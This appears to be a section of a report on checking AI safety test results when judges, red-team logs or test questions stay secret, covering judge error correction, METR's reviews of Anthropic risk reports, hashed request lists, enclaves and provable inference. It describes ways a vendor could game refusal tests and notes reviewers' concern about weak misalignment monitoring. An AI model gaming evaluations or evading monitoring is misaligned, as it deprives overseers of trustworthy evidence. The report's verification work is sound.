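true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful answers caught − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the vendor says only that its judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 responses, made up of 50 harmful answers and 50 refusals. If all seven errors were harmful answers the judge missed, the corrected rate is 7.0%. If five were missed harmful answers and two were refusals it marked as harmful, the corrected rate is 2.3%. The vendor should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

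Even then, 100 checks are too few. In the second case, the method Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from checking only 50 refusals, so further checks should focus on refusals. For a test with only 200 responses, having people read them all would be simpler.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge flags harmful and harmless answers at similar rates. If a judge flags 55% of harmful answers and 45% of harmless ones, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. Testers can reuse a correction for another model only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe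 responses for harmful ones but rarely made this mistake with other models.

The 2025 competition let participants appeal the judge's decisions to human experts at the government institutes. Appeals can correct successes the judge missed, but participants had little reason to appeal when the judge wrongly credited them with a success.

#### Judges with their own idea of safety

A vendor can publish its criteria and still not know whether the model judge follows them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges a safety policy and then changed it. One new version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another treated every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even neutral requests for information. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts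 on average, but they changed only about 5%.

The judges' accuracy with no policy was also within two percentage points of their accuracy with the original one. This suggests that they mostly applied a definition of safety learned in training, which happened to resemble the policy. They followed instructions better when these did not conflict with their training. For example, most could follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers kept the altered policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts.

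In their main experiments, Alloula and colleagues asked judges to classify users' requests, whereas a refusal test classifies the model's responses. They report that, for both requests and responses, agreement with people on standard examples did not predict which judges would follow a changed policy.

A third party that uses the vendor's criteria with a different judge may be applying a different definition of safety. It should use the vendor's judge for the rerun if it can. To check whether that judge follows the vendor's policy, it can write a few dozen test responses that the policy and common practice would treat differently. If a bank forbids its assistant to recommend individual shares, for example, these might include friendly, otherwise harmless share tips.

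### Can anyone reproduce a creative search?

Some testers doubt that reproduction makes sense for human red teaming. CSET calls the practice highly subjective, because a company's guesses about what might go wrong determine whom it recruits and what they look for, and describes the result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. Even the original team could not repeat its search, since it now knows what works. Chouldechova and colleagues add that some red teaming is meant to find problems nobody had thought of, not to measure anything. A team that repeats another team's work is unlikely to find such problems.

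But an outsider can reproduce much of the work around the creative part:

- **The log.** The outsider can resend the attacks, several times each, and compare how often they work with what the vendor reported.
- **The judgments.** New raters can read the transcripts without seeing the original verdicts. This needs no access to the model and also works for a team that found nothing.
- **The coverage.** The outsider can count the attempts by type of harm, language, tool and attacker. If the vendor's team made 3,000 attempts but only 40 concerned biological weapons, its finding of "nothing" on that subject is compatible with a success rate of 7%, even if all 40 were independent.

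Some evidence also suggests that large groups give fairly stable results. In the competition, the models' ranking by success rate stayed broadly the same from early on. Replaying the collected attacks gave a similar order, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer clearly the worst. The replayed attacks came from the same participants, so the replay is weaker evidence than a second competition with new people would be. These results are also of little use for judging a team of five, where one person's idea can decide the result.

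Checking the log, the judgments and the coverage can show that the vendor described its red teaming accurately, but not whether other attackers would have found more. To find that out, the third party has to repeat the red teaming with its own team, which should not see the vendor's attacks until it has finished. CSET would like testers to be able to say that one system was red-teamed well compared with another, and records of both teams' coverage and attacker hours would allow at least a rough comparison.

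## Checking results when tools or test questions stay secret

To check a red team's log or rerun the 6% test, an outsider needs attacks, requests and transcripts that the vendor may refuse to publish. Vendors have real reasons for secrecy, but they usually withhold more than those reasons justify. An outsider can check parts of a result while the materials stay secret, for example by having an auditor read them or by running the test on a computer that hides its contents from both sides.

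### Reasons for secrecy

The most common reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. A good harness can take months to build, and a company that sells red teaming has little left to sell once its attacks are public. Vendors also worry about what competitors could learn from internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed parts of the report to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Protecting such information is a good reason to withhold code and training methods, but a poor one to withhold the temperature, the number of attempts or the number of excluded outputs, which would help a competitor very little. A vendor can also still show the secret material to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

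Secrecy between competitors also harms safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and see whether it works. Cotra adds that published evidence lets outside scientists form their own views and makes it easier to tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one.

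Another reason for secrecy is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on the 200 requests may refuse those and still answer others like them. This is a strong argument for hiding a test from the vendor whose model will take it, but a weaker one for hiding a vendor's own test from everyone else. The vendor already has the requests, so secrecy doesn't stop it from training on them. Publication would mainly spoil the list for future models. The snapshot behind the 6% claim is fixed, so the vendor could publish the requests once it had replaced them, and a rerun on that snapshot would still be valid.

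Some material is dangerous to publish. If the requests are about biological weapons, the 12 answers might help someone build one. The requests usually give away less, although an expert's question can reveal which step of a process is difficult. The 188 refusals should contain almost nothing harmful, so the vendor could withhold the 12 answers and the most revealing requests, and publish the rest. If the requests are about adult content, this reason for secrecy hardly applies.

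Finally, a published attack can help attackers because it may still work on other companies' models after the original vendor has fixed the weakness. In the later Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. A vendor should therefore warn other vendors and wait before publishing. But if the vendor sent every request in the 6% test in plain words, the test contains no attacks, and this reason would justify hiding only the details of the filters.

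### Results that rest on undisclosed material

That competition's published result rests on a secret attack collection. Readers can recalculate the overall success rate from the totals and try their own attacks on the models that are still available. But they can't replay the original attacks, look for near-duplicates among them or read the responses that counted as successes.

The vendors could check somewhat more, since each received the attacks that had worked on its own models. Google, for instance, could look into the high attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the low one against Opus 4.5. Only the two government institutes with the full data could check the whole ranking.

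Outside evaluators also withhold information. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, includes an appendix on methods, but Cotra acknowledges that METR did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as a METR employee can. That may be true of the evidence in the report, but a reader can't rerun the analysis to check whether METR missed anything.

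### Seven ways to check a secret test

The table compares the main options. In it, "hash" means a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and that changes if anything in the file changes. "Protected hardware" means a computer that hides what it is processing, even from the company that operates it.

| Method | What goes in | Who learns what | What it can prove | Where it fails |
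|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a regulator or auditor only | Requests, transcripts and logs | The reviewer reads them; the public gets a verdict | The record supports the claim, in the reviewer's opinion | Readers have to trust the reviewer, and the vendor may control what the reviewer publishes |
| Review on the vendor's premises | The same, plus staff and internal systems | The reviewer sees more but may have to leave it there | The same, or more if the vendor allows a rerun | It takes a lot of work, and the vendor controls the machines |
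| Random sample | Some of the requests and transcripts | The public sees the sample | Errors are common or rare in the rest | A small sample misses rare errors, and the vendor may choose a flattering one |
| Hash published before the test | A hash of the list of requests | The public sees only the hash | The list has not changed since that date | The list may be biased, and the hash does not cover the result |
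| Outsider's test in protected hardware | The vendor's model and the outsider's test, both encrypted | Neither side sees the other's material | A particular model got a particular result on a particular test | The hardware may have flaws, and the test may be poor |
| Cryptographic proof | A fixed model, a prompt and a reply | The checker does not see the model's weights | That model produced that reply | It is expensive and does not by itself cover the filters, the judge or the score |
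| Independent replication | The outsider's own requests, harness and judge | The vendor may see the requests | The claim holds, or fails, with other materials | A different result has several possible explanations |

### Confidential review: METR and Anthropic

Disclosure laws give some regulators and auditors access to material the public can't see, but most detailed evidence on how such access works comes from voluntary reviews. METR carried out several at Anthropic in 2026. One concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in redacted form in August. In it, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low.

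#### What the reviewers saw

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nobody reran Anthropic's tests for the review.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

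The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn the verdict, but they matter for the next model. If the risk is low because today's models have limited abilities, a more capable model could be dangerous even with the same monitoring.

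#### What the public still cannot check

Public readers know that the withheld examples exist and roughly what the reviewers concluded from them. But they can't check whether the examples are typical or whether the reviewers interpreted them correctly.

Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback did not change any of their conclusions. The published review was quite critical, so Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to suppress criticism in this case. But readers never see the reviews that vendors veto, so where vetoes are common, published reviews will probably be more favorable on average than the full set of reviews.

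METR got much deeper access for its study of how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is about half a year's work for one person, more than most researchers or buyers could devote to checking a single claim. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

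The deeper access produced a report that the public is less able to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such disclosures let readers judge how much they have to take on trust. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A third party negotiating confidential access should ask for the same right, since granting it would do an honest vendor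 little harm.

#### How a public version can mislead

Redaction can make a claim sound more certain than the evidence warrants. In its public risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI brought to its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was more hesitant in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

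METR's reviewers could consider the private figures. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A confidential reviewer can also ask questions and get a document corrected. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version. METR released its original and updated reviews so that readers could compare them (METR, 2026).

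A reviewer with the 200 transcripts from the 6% test could recount the answers and find the judge's mistakes in an afternoon. Public readers would have to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer's word would be better evidence than the vendor's word alone.

### Releasing a random sample

A vendor that won't publish all its transcripts can publish some of them. This works best for finding common errors. Suppose the judge counted 188 outputs as refusals, but 20 of them were actually answers. An outsider who reads 30 of the 188, chosen at random, has a 97% chance of finding at least one of these errors.

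The sample gives only a rough estimate of the problem's size. If the outsider finds three missed answers in 30, the 95% interval for the share of missed answers runs from about 3% to 26%. Assuming the 12 reported answers are genuine, the model's true rate on this run could then be between 9% and 30%. The outsider would know that the reported 6% was too low and would have a good argument for seeing the remaining transcripts.

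The outsider, not the vendor, must choose the sample. A vendor that knew about the 20 errors could keep drawing sets of 30 until one contained none of them, which would take about 40 draws on average and almost no time on a computer. The outsider should choose only after the vendor has fixed its records, so that the vendor can't edit the chosen transcripts. Published requests may also end up in training data, so a vendor that releases 30 for every model will gradually use up its list.

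### A worked example: the hash of the 200 requests

In the sample record for the 6% test, the snapshot dates from March 14, 2026. Suppose the vendor publishes a hash of its list of 200 requests on March 20, runs the test on April 1 and reports that the model answered 12 of the requests. In June, the vendor shows the list to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor hashes the file and gets the same string that the vendor published in March.

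SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a string usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The match therefore shows that the vendor had settled on these 200 requests by March 20, so it can't have dropped the ones that went badly on April 1 or replaced them with easier ones.

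This works only if the vendor published the hash somewhere it could not backdate, such as an independent archive. The vendor must also keep the exact file, because even an extra space would change the hash. If an outsider might guess the contents, the vendor should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise the outsider could hash each guess and check for a match.

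The match leaves several questions open:

- **The choice of requests.** Between March 14 and 20, the vendor could have tried 1,000 requests on the snapshot and found that it answered 200 of them. It could then have built its list from 12 of those and 188 that the model had refused. If the model treats the same request in much the same way each time, the April test would give about 6%, although the rate on the original 1,000 was 20%.
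- **Other lists.** The vendor could have published hashes of ten lists and shown the auditor only the one with the best result. If the model answers 10% of such requests, a single random list of 200 has about a 3% chance of giving 12 answers or fewer. With ten lists, there is a 28% chance that at least one does.
- **Training.** The vendor knew the requests and could have trained the model to refuse them in particular.
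- **The rest of the test.** The hash covers only the list. The vendor could still have changed the filters, the harness or the judge's instructions after seeing the results, or run the test several times.

The auditor can resolve some of these doubts by reading the requests, asking how the vendor chose them and requesting the logs of all earlier runs. If the vendor had published the hash before March 14, it could not have chosen the requests by trying them on the finished snapshot, although it could have tried them on an earlier version. It could also have hashed a pool of 2,000 requests and used a later public lottery draw to select 200. The pool might still be too easy, but the vendor could not have favored the easiest requests in it.

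A hash of the whole plan, including the harness, the judge's instructions and the number of runs, would expose changes to those as well. After the test, the vendor could publish a separate hash for each transcript. An outsider could then draw a random sample knowing that the vendor could not edit the transcripts afterwards. But this would not show that the transcripts were genuine when the vendor hashed them.

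All this takes almost no effort, but until the vendor releases the list, the public cannot check that the string of characters matches it and has to rely on the auditor's word.

### Tests inside protected hardware

In protected hardware, a third party can test a vendor's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area, called an enclave, that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for such tests:

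1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. The processor signs a statement of what software is running, using a key that nobody can extract.
2. The vendor and the auditor check the statement. The vendor then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The processor signs a second statement, which ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This goes into a public log.
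5. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which refuses to load a model whose hash differs from the audited one.

Without the last step, a vendor could pass the test with one model and sell another, a problem most audits don't address. But this step requires the vendor to serve customers from enclaves as well.

#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tried the procedure on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times as much as the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. Most of the difference arose because the enclave had no GPU, and it cost only about 2.2 times as much as a similar ordinary processor. The researchers think the total overhead could be as low as fivefold with GPUs that support enclaves.

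A small test is still practical despite these ratios. If each of the 200 requests gets a 500-token reply, the whole test would cost about $6. It would take 15 hours instead of eight minutes, but most audits can wait that long.

Model size is a more serious limit. The researchers had to compress Llama to fit it into the enclave's memory, and it scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59% for the less compressed version on the GPU. The enclave can certify that a compressed copy came from a particular original, but the score still measures the copy's performance. Today's leading models are far larger and might not fit even on one GPU.

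#### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluation used enclaves with GPUs on Google's own cloud. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The announcement gives no scores or costs and refers readers to a technical report for the findings.

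OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model from 2025. OpenMined is the non-profit behind PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. AVERI, an AI auditing organization, tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had used the same software with GPT-2 and a public dataset, so neither side had any secrets to protect.

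The pilot shows that two organizations can do this with real secrets, a considerable advance on the 2024 trial. NIST has also arranged to use OpenMined's software for evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the enclave service, so the evaluators had to trust that the enclave's design kept Google out. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, everyone had to trust Amazon in the same way. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several companies' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one of them could leak the model or the questions, and researchers have already found several ways to attack enclaves.

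Enclaves work best when outside evaluators bring their own test. An enclave could also run the vendor's secret list of 200 requests and certify that this model answered 12 of them, but that would not show whether the list was a good test. If the enclave releases only the total, as in *Attestable Audits*, nobody can read the responses to find the judge's mistakes. An evaluator should test its judge on other responses first, or arrange to see the replies to its own prompts.

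### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a response, even to someone who doesn't trust the computer it ran on. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the vendor can then prove that each response came from that model.

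Anthropic and its collaborators built a prototype called FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports the performance figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A one-time step that fixes which model is being used takes about 39 minutes. After that, a powerful GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Proving uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

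For 200 requests of that length, the proofs would take about half an hour to generate and an hour to check, and would fill 3.8 gigabytes. A vendor could easily do this for one test, though probably not for all its customers. The model is 50 times larger than the one in the *Attestable Audits* prototype, but the overhead is of the same order of magnitude, although the two comparisons used different hardware and baselines.

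FlashProve proves which model replied, but not that the score is right. If the vendor's filters were on, they blocked or changed some outputs, and a proof about the model doesn't cover that filtering. The judge needs checking too. Outsiders who can read the replies can apply their own judge. If the replies stay secret, the vendor would also have to prove that a particular judge gave particular verdicts and that 12 of them were "answered". The vendor could also generate several replies to each request and provide proofs only for the refusals, unless the rules fixed the random seed and the number of tries beforehand.

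The software may also contain mistakes. The team used the proof checker Lean to show that the protocol is sound, meaning it does not accept false claims. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. For now, the prototype is better suited to experiments than to settling disputes.

### Replication without the vendor's materials

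An outsider who gets nothing from the vendor beyond ordinary access and permission can still write 200 requests and send them to the model. The vendor may see the requests as they arrive, so the outsider should ask for a promise not to store or train on them. Google has protected outside evaluators' prompts both with contracts and with systems that keep no logs.

If the vendor reports 6% and the outsider gets 20%, it is hard to tell whether the model or the choice of requests is responsible, because the vendor's list is secret. Both sides could narrow this down by running their lists on the same open model and publishing only the rates. Suppose that model answers 15% of the vendor's requests and 45% of the outsider's, using the same judge. The outsider's requests are then about three times as likely to get an answer, so a model that scores 6% on the vendor's list could be expected to score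 about 18% on the outsider's, which is close to the 20% the outsider found.

This comparison is rough, because different requests can be difficult for different models, and the outsider has to trust the vendor's figure for the open model. But the vendor doesn't have to reveal any requests. If the open model instead answers about the same share of both lists, the choice of requests is less likely to explain the difference between 6% and 20%, and the outsider has a much stronger case for asking an auditor to review the vendor's transcripts.
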